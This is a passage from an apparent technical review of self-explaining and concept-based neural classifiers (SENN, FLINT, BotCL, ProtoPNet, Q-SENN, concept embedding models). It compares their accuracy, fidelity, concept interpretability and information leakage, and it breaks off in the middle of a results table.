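Fidelity is the share of inputs for which the predictor and the explainer choose the same class. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from 90.2% on ImageNet to 99.1% on CIFAR-10. FLINT's fidelity on the four small-image datasets ranged from 90.8% on QuickDraw to 98.7% on MNIST.

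Suppose the predictor answers "cardinal" but the explainer's highest total is for "summer tanager". The user can still look up the explainer's lower total for "cardinal", but it either leaves out whatever led the predictor to choose "cardinal" or gives it too little weight.

On ImageNet, the two branches disagree on 9.8% of the pictures, and the predictor is 5.4 points more accurate. They can't both be right when they disagree, so the predictor must be right in at least 55% of those cases and the explainer in at most 23%. The explanation therefore tends to fail where the predictor has the better answer, which is also where a user might most want to know how the predictor reached it. On QuickDraw, FLINT's two parts are almost equally accurate but disagree on 9.2% of the sketches, so they must be right about equally often on those sketches.

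Parekh and colleagues argue that an explanation may still be useful if the predictor's class is near the top of the explainer's list. On CUB, the explainer's first choice matched the predictor's for 80.0% of the birds, and the predictor's species was among the explainer's top five for 96.7%. The top-five figure is somewhat reassuring, but when the explainer ranks a species fourth, its explanation does not show why the predictor chose that species.

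They also suggest treating disagreement between the predictor and the explainer as a warning about the prediction. For QuickDraw's "apple" class, the predictor was right and the explainer clearly wrong on only three test sketches. None of the three looked like an apple, and a statistical test confirmed that they were outliers. But the predictor had classified them correctly, so the warning would have flagged unusual drawings rather than wrong predictions.

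### What agreement leaves open

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that if 10% of explanations are wrong and users can't tell which, they can't trust any of them. Here the user can at least see when the two labels differ. Rudin's other argument, that an explainer can match a model's outputs almost perfectly while using different features, is harder to answer. For example, an explainer could use race to accurately imitate a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, because race is correlated with both. Its explanation, that the model predicts rearrest because the person is black, would be false even though the predictions match.

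An explainer that uses the predictor's hidden layers is less able to do this, but the two parts still differ in their final steps. Parekh and colleagues concede that this difference makes it impossible to guarantee complete faithfulness.

Designers can also raise fidelity without improving the explanation. On the QuickDraw sketches, FLINT's explainer agreed with the predictor 78.0% of the time when it used the 9th convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, 85.6% with the 13th layer and 96.0% with the 16th. Later layers are closer to the network's output, so less of the computation is left for the concepts to explain. Fidelity also rose with the number of concepts. In another QuickDraw test, it was 19.5% with four concepts, 57.6% with eight and 90.8% with 24.

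An explainer can also agree closely with a predictor without capturing what makes it good. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied simple models fitted to imitate regression networks. Some imitated a network closely but missed its predictive gains over simpler models, and several predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The ImageNet result looks similar, since the explainer agrees with the predictor nine times out of ten but loses most of the predictor's lead over the SENN.

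### For and against separating the two jobs

Parekh and colleagues separate prediction from explanation because they consider them different tasks, judged by different standards, that need not use the same kind of model. A SENN does both with one formula, so a constraint that makes the formula easier to read may also make it less accurate. With separate parts, the predictor can be whatever network works best.

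*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) rates a post-hoc explanation by the accuracy of a predictor built from it. The black box reached an AUC of 0.917, meaning it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time. An interpretable model, a sum of one curve per input variable, reached 0.900. The predictors built from explanations came close to the black box, so a user who kept the black box and explained it afterwards lost little.

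The main objection is that the explanation no longer causes the prediction. If a birdwatcher corrects "crested head" to 0, the explainer's output may change to "summer tanager", but the predictor's output will still be "cardinal". Sarkar and colleagues tested interventions by setting the strongest concepts to zero. In the version with concept labels, this cut the concept branch's accuracy on birds to 32.59%, but it would not have changed the predictor's accuracy of 65.28%.

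Sarkar and colleagues criticise post-hoc methods because, when an explanation looks wrong, nobody can tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. Their design has much the same problem. FLINT's results are also a reason to doubt how much joint training helps. When Parekh and colleagues froze trained black-box models and trained only the explainers, fidelity on CIFAR-10 was 89.1%, compared with 93.2% for joint training. On the other three datasets, the separately trained explainers had about the same fidelity or slightly higher. These models may therefore be closer to post-hoc explanation than the label "self-explaining" suggests.

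A model can compute its prediction from concepts and still barely depend on them. Parekh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the concept values within each picture and recomputing the class. The SENN lost only 0.5 points of accuracy on MNIST and 0.3 on QuickDraw, though it lost 17.5 on CIFAR-10. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that a SENN can keep its prediction when its concepts change. FLINT's explainer lost between 74 and 88 points on every dataset, so it depends heavily on its concepts, but FLINT's predictor never uses them.

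A weaker standard requires only that an explanation be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models, calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the cardinal example, seeing the explanation would have to help people predict whether the predictor would change its answer if the crest were missing. An explainer could pass this test without affecting the prediction, but a high fidelity score on ordinary photographs does not show that it would pass.

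### Letting the explainer decide

To address the objection, Parekh and colleagues propose discarding the predictor after training and using the explainer's output instead. The concepts then determine the prediction, but the model may be less accurate.

Predicting from the concepts alone can lose much more accuracy than the original papers suggest. Garg, Vemuri and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Advancing Ante Hoc Explainable Models through Generative Adversarial Networks*, re-ran Sarkar and colleagues' model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The predictor reached 64.46% accuracy and the concepts alone reached 44.65%. With a gap of 20 points, the two can agree on at most about 80% of the pictures. Garg and colleagues then replaced the decoder with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real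 ones. The best concepts-only score with this change was barely higher, at 46.19%.

Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, tested both designs on larger images, with the concepts making the prediction. On CUB, a ResNet-50 black box reached 80.56%, FLINT 77.2% and Sarkar and colleagues' model 51.76%. On Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models, the scores in the same order were 82.28%, 75.95% and 50.02%. All three were within a point of each other at sorting faces into young and old, a two-way choice that requires far less information from the concepts than choosing among 200 species. The team's new model, VisCoIN, learns its concepts with the help of a pretrained image generator and came within 1.1 points of the black box on CUB. Because the team designed VisCoIN, they had more reason to tune it than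 the older models.

The same paper tested whether the concepts with the largest contributions affect the prediction by removing them, redrawing the picture without them and classifying the result. On birds and cars, removing these concepts in the two older models lowered the probability of the predicted class no more than removing random concepts did. The test may be unfair to the older models because their decoders redraw large photographs poorly. If the redrawn bird is already unrecognisable, removing a concept can do little to lower the probability further.

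## Image classifiers that discover their own concepts

A classifier can predict from discovered concepts alone and lose less accuracy than Sarkar and colleagues' model did. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes BotCL ("bottleneck concept learner"), which finds concepts without labels for them and predicts only from those concepts. On photographs, it was slightly more accurate than the black-box model it was compared with.

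### How BotCL finds a concept

A ResNet backbone turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each with its own list of features. For every concept, BotCL learns a vector, compares it with the features of each cell and gives the cell an attention score between 0 and 1. It then adds up the scores and applies tanh, a function that levels off at 1, to get the concept's activation. Suppose two cells over a cardinal's head score 0.9 and 0.8 for concept 3, and the other cells score close to 0. The activation is then tanh(1.7) ≈ 0.94. The attention scores show which part of the picture activated the concept.

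A training penalty of (|2t − 1| − 1)² pushes each activation t towards 0 or 1. The penalty is about 0.01 at t = 0.94 and 1 at t = 0.5, so the activations end up nearly binary. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they increased the penalty, because the activations also carry information such as how much of the picture a concept covers. Carrying this extra information is much the same as leakage in a CBM.

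A single linear layer turns the activations into class scores. Its weights are the same for every image, so BotCL has no relevance network through which class information could bypass the concepts.

Without concept labels, the model has to learn its concepts from other losses. The most important is a contrastive loss, which compares pairs of training pictures. It rescales the activations from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1, multiplies the two pictures' values for each concept, and adds up the products. The total, s, is high if the pictures agree on most concepts. The loss is −log σ(s) for two pictures of the same class and −log(1 − σ(s)) for two of different classes, where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

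With four concepts, two cardinals with activations 1, 1, 0 and 0 get a total of 4 and a loss of 0.02. A summer tanager with 1, 0, 0 and 0 differs from them in one concept, which gives a total of 2 and a loss of 2.13, so training pushes the two species further apart. Wang and colleagues call this self-supervision, although the loss uses the class labels. The loss is lower when the concepts separate the classes, whether or not a birdwatcher would recognise them.

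A consistency loss makes the features in a concept's region similar from picture to picture, so one concept does not cover a wing in one photograph and a foot in another. A distinctiveness loss makes the average features of different concepts dissimilar. Neither loss had much effect on accuracy for photographs.

### Results, and the trouble with redrawing photographs

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of BotCL with a SENN's reconstruction loss instead of the contrastive one. The table gives accuracies in percent, and its black box is a LeNet for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. BotCL had 20 concepts for MNIST, 15 for the synthetic shapes and 50 for photographs.

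| Model | CUB | ImageNet, first 200 classes | MNIST | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 73.1 | 78.6 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| SENN | 64.2 | 67.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 72.5 | 75.2 | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 69.3 | 72.0 | 98.3 | 78.5 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 74.0 | 79.5 | 98.0 | 99.8 |

BotCL beats the black box by 0.9 points on both sets of photographs, but the paper does not report how much the scores vary between training runs. BotCL was also trained with the contrastive loss, which raised its accuracy on CUB considerably, and a black box trained with a similar loss might do better too. The result is good evidence that a classifier using 50 discovered concepts can match an ordinary one on 200 classes, but weak evidence that the concepts themselves improve accuracy.

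The two BotCL rows are a direct test of reconstruction. The version with reconstruction is slightly more accurate on MNIST but less accurate on CUB (by 4.7 points), ImageNet (7.5 points) and the synthetic shapes (21.3 points).

MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so a part such as the sharp corner of a seven almost always appears in the same place. A decoder that receives "corner present" can draw it roughly where it belongs. A cardinal can appear at any size, facing either way, in front of leaves or snow, and "crest present" does not specify the size, direction or background. The synthetic shapes are simple, but their positions and colours are random, and the activations do not record either. The easiest way to reduce the error on a photograph is probably to describe whatever covers the most pixels, which is often the background. This would be consistent with the original SENN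 learning mostly colours and patterns on CIFAR-10.

Reconstruction probably explains part of why the SENN is less accurate than the black box, by 8.9 points on CUB and 11.3 on ImageNet. It can't explain the whole gap, because BotCL with reconstruction still beats the SENN by about 5 points on both. The SENN also reached 98.4% on the synthetic shapes, where reconstruction severely reduced BotCL's accuracy, perhaps because the SENN's relevance network made up for poor concepts.

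*C-SENN* makes a similar change to the modified SENN, which keeps the original SENN's relevance scores. It replaces the modified model's discriminator, which had replaced the decoder, with two contrastive losses. One makes concept values more similar for street scenes with the same action labels. The other compares each scene with a copy in which noise covers everything except the objects a detector found, making each concept respond similarly to both versions and keeping different concepts uncorrelated.

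The F1 score rose by about 15 points for right turns and 8 for left turns, with smaller gains for the other two actions. The concepts correlated only weakly with the 21 human labels. *C-SENN* presents this as a chance to discover something new, but concepts that mean very little would also correlate weakly with the labels.

BotCL is about as accurate as its black-box counterpart with up to about 200 classes, but less accurate on larger subsets of ImageNet. A likely reason is that the combinations of concepts for different classes become more alike as classes are added, so each error in detecting a concept reduces accuracy more. A shortage of combinations cannot be the cause, since 50 yes-or-no concepts allow about a quadrillion. *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) suggests adding concepts. In tests with 10 or 50 classes, accuracy peaked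 at 100 to 150 concepts, but training failed at 300 or more.

### Comparing pictures with learned examples

ProtoPNet, a prototype network from 2019, uses pieces of training pictures instead of concepts. Each class has a fixed number of prototypes, and the model finds the patch of the new picture that best matches each one. The similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance between the features of the patch and those of the prototype, and ε is a small constant. A linear layer then adds up the similarities. Training periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture, so that people can look at it. The explanation for a cardinal might be that its head looks like the head in a particular training photograph. However, a person may not see a resemblance between patches whose features are close, and *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023)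 cites two studies that found such mismatches.

In *ProtoVAE*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) argue that tying prototypes to actual training pictures lowers accuracy. Their model learns prototypes as free points in feature space and uses a decoder to draw them. Because the decoder works from the full list of features, the similarity scores that determine the class don't have to contain the whole picture, unlike a SENN's concept values.

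They rebuilt the older models, including the SENN, on the same small backbone as their own. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over four runs. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Black box | SENN | FLINT explainer | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 94.7 | 99.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 | 85.4 | 91.9 |
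| CIFAR-10 | 83.9 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 67.8 | 84.6 |
| QuickDraw | 86.7 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 58.7 | 87.5 |
| SVHN | 92.3 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 92.2 |

This table includes a matched black box for CIFAR-10, which the 2018 SENN paper lacked. The SENN trails the black box by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than a point on the two digit datasets. The 7.4-point gap on QuickDraw is less certain, because Parekh and colleagues had found the SENN as accurate as their black box on those sketches.

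A year later, *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023), from the same team, proposed KMEx, a method that needs no retraining. KMEx removes the final layer of a trained black box, groups the training pictures of each class into a few clusters by their features, using the k-means algorithm, and takes the cluster centres as prototypes. A new picture gets the class of the nearest prototype. The comparison leaves out the SENN, and all the models in it use a ResNet-34. STL-10 has ten classes of photographs, and the task on CelebA is to tell men from women.

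| Dataset | Black box | FLINT explainer | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE | KMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| SVHN | 92.6 | 91.1 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 85.3 |
| STL-10 | 91.8 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 85.6 | 91.9 |
| QuickDraw | 86.5 | 87.3 | 87.8 | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| CelebA | 98.5 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.3 |

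KMEx stays within 0.3 points of the black box, which is not very surprising because the backbone has already learned to group pictures by class. Its explanation is limited to showing which training pictures a new picture resembles, without showing which of their properties matter. ProtoVAE matched its black box in 2022 but now falls 6.2 points short on STL-10.

ProtoPNet's scores differ even more between the two papers. On QuickDraw it scored 58.7% in 2022 and 87.8% in 2023, while the black box's score barely changed. In 2023 the team used a different backbone and a version of ProtoPNet that compares whole pictures. Since the same researchers got scores 29 points apart, a low score for an older model in another team's table is weak evidence about its design.

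The 2023 paper also counted unused prototypes, meaning those that are never the closest match for any training picture. Depending on the dataset, 16% to 70% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were unused, as were up to 64% of ProtoVAE's. KMEx had none, since each of its prototypes is the centre of a group of pictures. Unused prototypes don't help a reader understand how the model classifies. BotCL has a similar problem on MNIST, where only 8 of its 20 concepts became active.

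### Q-SENN and its three possible weights

Q-SENN, the "quantized self-explaining neural network" of Norrenbrock and colleagues, handles all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its weights do not depend on the input, so despite its name it lacks the most distinctive feature of a SENN. Each concept has a fixed weight of α, 0 or −α for each class, with the same α throughout, so it counts for the class, against it or not at all. Constant weights also make the stability penalty unnecessary, which makes the model easier to train on large pictures. Its structure is closer to that of a CBM with a linear final layer and no concept labels.

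To build a Q-SENN, Norrenbrock and colleagues train an ordinary network, select 50 of its features and fit a linear layer on them. They keep only the largest weights, five per class on average, and replace each with the average size of the kept weights, preserving its sign. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, weights of 0.9, −0.7 and 0.05 would become 0.8, −0.8 and 0. The researchers then hold this layer fixed while the rest of the network adapts to it, and repeat the cycle several times.

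The rounding discourages concepts that stand for a single class. On CUB, 1,000 non-zero weights connect 50 concepts to 200 species, so each concept is used for 20 species on average. When a concept's value rises, the scores of all the species it counts in favour of rise by the same amount, so it can't single out one of them. The rounding also makes concepts more like yes-or-no properties. In a clustering test, 80% of them had values that fell into two distinct groups, compared with 53% without rounding.

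The table gives percentage accuracies with a ResNet-50. The last column uses the birds that Koh and colleagues pasted onto new backgrounds.

| Model | CUB | ImageNet | Birds on shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 86.7 | 76.1 | 39.4 |
| Black box cut to five weights per class | 77.7 | 58.0 | 36.0 |
| Joint CBM | 82.2 | – | 36.9 |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 74.3 | 67.3 |

Q-SENN reaches 85.9% accuracy on CUB, 0.8 points below its matched black box. With two other backbones, DenseNet and Inception, the gap is 1.8 points, the same as on ImageNet. Keeping the gap this small depends on training the network further after its weights are cut. Cutting an ordinary network to five weights per class without further training lowers accuracy by 9 points on CUB and 18 on ImageNet.

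On the shuffled backgrounds, Q-SENN beats the black box by 28 points, presumably because the species share its concepts. But with Inception it scores 50.5%, compared with 47.9% for the black box and 51.8% for the CBM. The CBM's advantage over the black box, which Koh and colleagues found with Inception, disappears with ResNet-50. Both designs' resistance to misleading backgrounds evidently depends a lot on the backbone.

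### Richer concepts since 2025

Later models mostly try to convey more information with a small number of concepts. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no concepts but attaches a list of numbers to each. A small network uses these numbers to compute the concept's weights for each picture. On seven datasets, the model's accuracy was within about two points of a black box's. The hardest test was to distinguish the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with only 30 concepts. On that test, the model's accuracy was up to 17% higher than ProtoPNet's and up to 50% higher than that of BotCL with reconstruction. Since its weights vary with the picture, as a SENN's do, some of that accuracy may come from information that the yes-or-no values do not contain.

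*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) extends BotCL's attention mechanism to medical images. The model places 12 concepts on each of the 12 layers of DINOv3, a large frozen backbone, and adds up the contributions of all 144. On photographs of skin lesions, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 86.1%, compared with 79.5% for BotCL and 71.1% for a linear probe on the last layer. With concepts on only one layer, the model scored 80.0%, so much of the gain comes from using all the layers. The paper doesn't report results for a black box trained end to end on the same data, but the best published results on this task, from 85.3% to 87.5%, suggest that such a network would do about as well.

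A doctor cannot weigh 144 concepts, so Huang and colleagues sort them into four to six scales, each with a group of diagnoses at either end. A scale's contribution to a diagnosis is the sum of its concepts' contributions, so sorting the concepts this way does not change any prediction.

### Checking that a concept means something to a person

To test whether people could recognise BotCL's concepts, Wang and colleagues showed online workers the pictures that activated each concept most strongly, with the relevant region highlighted. The workers described each concept with words from a list of body parts, colours, textures, actions and backgrounds, or answered "none of them".

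On CUB, the workers found something to describe in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for concepts that the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Their agreement on the words scored 0.53, compared with 0.60 for the hand-marked concepts and 0.20 for the scribbles. But the bird concepts in this study came from a model with 20 concepts for 50 species, while the 74.0% accuracy is for a model with 50 concepts for 200 species. The workers also saw only the strongest examples, so their answers are little guide to what a moderate activation means.

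In an intruder test, De Santis and colleagues asked 72 people to find the one picture that did not belong with the others. Participants found it up to 25% more often with the new model's concepts than with BotCL's. But a person could find the intruder by noticing, for example, that all the other pictures show cardinals, so the test does not rule out concepts that stand for a single class.

If a dataset has human labels, researchers can match each label to the most similar discovered concept and measure how well the two agree. De Santis and colleagues did this on five datasets. The SENN's concepts agreed with the labels better than BotCL's on all five, with an F1 score of 0.41 against 0.37 on CUB, although BotCL was designed partly to improve on the SENN's concepts. Their own model scored 0.55. A low score is hard to interpret, because a concept can be meaningful even if the labels don't include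 it. *QPM* (2025) gives a convincing example, though only one, of a classifier that learned a meaningful concept without concept labels. It tells shiny cowbirds from bronzed cowbirds by eye colour, which is the only difference besides size given on the Cornell Lab's page about the two species.

Automatic naming is less reliable. Norrenbrock and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to choose one of CUB's 312 attributes for each Q-SENN concept. When they ranked the attributes by how well the human labels matched the concept, CLIP's choice came 43rd on average. That is much better than the average of about 157th expected by chance, but not good enough to trust a name without looking at the pictures. They did not test Q-SENN's concepts with people and say such experiments are still needed.

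Another approach is to plant a concept and check whether the model finds it. Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in their training pictures and on 5% of the other lesions, so the model learned to treat the dot as a sign of melanoma. One end of one scale carried 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma, and a vision-language model named that end "a green dot". Removing the scale raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0% on test pictures with the dot on the wrong lesions. The name, the pictures and the effect on the prediction all agree in this test. The evidence is weaker for the real clinical concepts. The skin scales are better than the diagnosis at predicting which structures dermatologists had marked, with an AUC of 0.69 against 0.58, but clinicians have not yet checked the names in a blinded test.

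Some recent models are trained to use concepts that people can recognise. In *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a vision-language model proposes concepts as phrases, and training favours phrases that both describe a picture and distinguish it from others. Every concept has a name from the start, but someone still has to check that the phrase fits the picture.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, a text classifier that finds 20 concepts with an attention mechanism much like BotCL's and uses language models to judge them. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a concept most strongly and briefly summarizes what they have in common. A smaller model then uses the summary to highlight matching words in other passages. If the summary captures the concept, these highlights should resemble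 the classifier's own attention, so the difference between the two serves as a training loss. When GPT-4o finds no common meaning, training suppresses the concept.

The extra loss reduced accuracy little, if at all. On seven tasks, ECO-Concept did as well as or slightly better than a black box built on the same language model, RoBERTa. People found the intruder among four passages 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This check matters because a model trained to score well with GPT-4o could have learned concepts that people find incoherent.

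Sun and colleagues also asked people to predict the classifier's output. For beer reviews, people were right 80.8% of the time without an explanation, 98.3% with one from ECO-Concept, and 95.0% with one from ProtoTEx, an older prototype model. Yet people had found the intruder among ProtoTEx's beer concepts only half the time, so an explanation can evidently help people predict a model's output even when they don't find its concepts coherent.

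## Concept embeddings and the dispute over leakage

When a model discovers its own concepts, someone has to work out what they mean. Human-labelled concepts avoid this problem, but an ordinary CBM passes only one number per concept to its classifier, which may be too little to identify the class. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) keeps the labels but represents each concept with a list of numbers, called an embedding.

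### Two vectors for each concept

In a concept embedding model (CEM), a backbone first turns the picture into a list of features. For each concept, one small layer computes a vector c⁺ from these features, which represents the concept as present, and another computes c⁻, which represents it as absent. In the bird model, each vector has 16 numbers. A scoring layer, shared by all the concepts, reads both vectors and predicts the probability p that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two:

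c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

The model joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts into one list (112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers for the bird data), and a linear layer computes the species scores from it. Training minimises the species error plus a weighted concept error, as in a jointly trained CBM.

The explanation consists of the probabilities. Two photographs with the same probabilities can still get different labels, because c⁺ and c⁻ also depend on the photograph. Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, and the model computes these values for "red breast":

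| | Photograph of a summer tanager | Photograph of a scarlet tanager |
|---|---|---|
| c⁺ | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| c⁻ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| p | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mixed vector | (1.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 1.9) |

The scoring layer in this example adds the two numbers in c⁺ and multiplies the sum by 1.1. The result is 2.2 for both birds, which converts to a probability of 0.9. If the final layer uses the first number of the mixed vector as the score for "summer tanager" and the second as the score for "scarlet tanager", it identifies both birds correctly. The explanation is "red breast, 90%" in both cases, although the vectors may actually encode the colour of the wings.

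A birdwatcher who confirms that the breast is red sets p to 1, and the mixed vectors become (2, 0) and (0, 2). In a CEM, this correction only selects one of two vectors that the network has already computed from the photograph, so it keeps the extra information, whereas in a CBM it would overwrite the score and erase any extra information in it. A procedure called RandInt trains the model to respond to corrections by replacing each predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time.

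### Accuracy with all the labels and with a quarter of them

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEMs with two kinds of CBM, one that rounds its concept scores to 0 or 1 and one that keeps them graded. They also tested a hybrid CBM, which adds unlabelled units to make its concept layer as large as the CEM's. The black box has the same architecture as the hybrid but is trained without concept labels. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over five runs.

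| Dataset | Black box | CBM, rounded | CBM, graded | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

The first three datasets are synthetic, and the CBMs fail on them for different reasons. In XOR, the concepts are complete, but the class depends on whether exactly one of the two is true, which a linear final layer cannot compute. In Dot, the two concepts omit information that the class depends on. In Trigonometry, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers, and the class is the sign of the sum of two of them. Those two have opposite signs half the time, and the concepts then provide no information about the class, so a classifier that uses only the true concept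 values can reach only about 75% accuracy. The rounded CBM comes close to this limit, while the graded one exceeds it by more than 20 points through leakage.

For CelebA, eight facial attributes define 256 classes, but the concept models get labels for only six of those attributes, which allow 64 combinations. The CEM is 3.8 points more accurate than the black box on CelebA and 3.7 points more accurate on CUB. The concept labels may explain some of this lead, since the black box has none. Concept labels also helped Koh and colleagues' multitask network become more accurate than the black box in their study.

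The lead on birds also depends on the set-up. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models on CUB with labels for 12 of its 27 attribute groups. Their black box reached 77.4% accuracy, their CBM 77.6% and their CEM 77.5%.

In the 2022 experiments, removing labels hardly affected the CEM. With 28 of the 112 attributes, chosen at random, its accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 77.1% with all of them, and it predicted 95.5% of the remaining concept labels correctly. The hybrid reached 77.2%. Both kinds of CBM lost more accuracy as labels became scarcer. The black box uses no concept labels, so its accuracy stayed at 73.4%. In another test with a quarter of the labels, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied the length of the vectors. CEMs matched or beat black boxes of the same size except when the vectors had only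 two numbers, and then they were less than 1.5 points behind.

The CBM that reached 77.6% with 12 attribute groups did not lose accuracy in this way, probably because it was trained jointly and could pass on unbounded scores, which allow more leakage than scores between 0 and 1.

The 2022 paper also argues that a CEM's vectors are more interpretable than a CBM's scores. Its alignment score measures how consistently photographs grouped by their representation of a concept share that concept's label. On CUB, the CEM scored 86.1, the graded CBM 80.8 and the black box 82.1. The black box probably scored well because grouping birds by species also sorts them by attribute. The score rises when a vector contains its concept, and it does not fall if the vector also contains other information. The CEM's vectors for "white wings" were close together for birds of the same species, and a linear probe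 on the concept layer predicted the 84 withheld attributes with 94.3% accuracy.

### Variable weights in another form

A CEM with a linear final layer has much in common with a SENN. If w is a class's list of weights for one concept, that concept contributes

p × (w · c⁺) + (1 − p) × (w · c⁻)

to the class score, where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Both bracketed terms are single numbers that depend on the picture, as a SENN's relevance scores do. In the tanager example, a red breast has a relevance of 2 for "summer tanager" in one photograph and 0 in the other. The CEM also has a relevance score for the concept's absence, so a concept with a probability of 0 can still raise or lower a class score. In a SENN, a concept with a value of 0 contributes nothing.

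The SENN has more freedom in setting its weights. With 112 concepts and 200 species, its relevance network can output 22,400 separate scores for each photograph. The CEM computes 2 × 112 × 16 = 3,584 numbers, and its fixed final weights determine how these affect every species. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the bird model's backbone supplies only 16 features to the layers that compute these numbers. However, 16 graded features are enough to distinguish many species, and a CEM has nothing like the SENN's stability penalty.

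A SENN's explanation includes the relevance scores, so a reader could see that "red breast" counted differently for the two tanagers. A CEM's explanation consists of concept probabilities, which would look the same for both birds.

### Measuring how much a model uses its side channel

Debot and Marra count a CEM's vectors as a side channel. Some researchers add side channels to reduce leakage, because the model can then pass class information along a separate path instead of distorting the concept scores to carry it. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists extra unsupervised concepts and side channels among the proposed remedies. The concept scores may then contain less leaked information, but the prediction depends partly on information that doesn't correspond to any named concept.

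Debot and Marra measure this dependence with the Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of pictures that keep their label when a fixed value, such as the average over the training set, replaces the side channel's output. In the tanager example, the two c⁺ vectors average to (1, 1), so both birds would get the same mixed vector and the model could no longer tell them apart.

The score can also be used as a training penalty, equal to β × the difference between the class probabilities before and after this replacement. A designer can choose how much accuracy to give up by changing β, which Debot and Marra varied from 0 to 5. They tested the penalty on CelebA and on MNIST-Addition, where a model adds two handwritten digits and the concepts identify the digits. These concepts are sufficient for the addition, and with the penalty, CEMs with a neural network as the final layer could be accurate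 while hardly using the side channel. An older remedy, switching the side channel off at random during training, helped less.

The tests also distinguish between interpretable inputs to the final layer and an interpretable final layer. A model may have only one of these, such as a simple final layer whose inputs mean nothing to a person, or named concepts fed into a neural network that nobody can follow. The two can conflict, since a model with a simple final layer may be accurate only with its side channel.

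Debot and Marra's penalty improved the response to corrections, but they add that a model can respond well and still have a low independence score, because it takes much of its answer from the side channel. This matters to the dispute over leakage, since much of the case for leakage rests on corrections.

### The case for a real bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues argue that a CBM's training does not impose a bottleneck. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise it for containing more, so a unit that encoded the whole picture could fully satisfy it. The label loss then encourages the unit to keep any other information that helps predict the class. Changing such a unit may therefore change other information along with the named concept.

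Their remedy, the minimal CBM, also predicts each unit from the true concept value. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and training penalises the squared distance between the unit and its target. A leaky CBM might give "red breast" a probability of 0.95 for summer tanagers and 0.85 for scarlet ones. The unit's raw values would be about 2.9 and 1.7, with penalties of about 0.003 and 1.6. Training pushes both values towards 3, which shrinks the difference between the species, and random noise added to the unit obscures the remaining difference. The penalty thus reduces I(Z;X|C), the information that a unit Z holds about the picture X beyond its concept C.

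To test the remedy, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes that help predict the class. They measured leakage as the share of the uncertainty about a withheld attribute that the concept layer removes, beyond what the true concept values already explain. In MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm, the task is to recognise an object's shape. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
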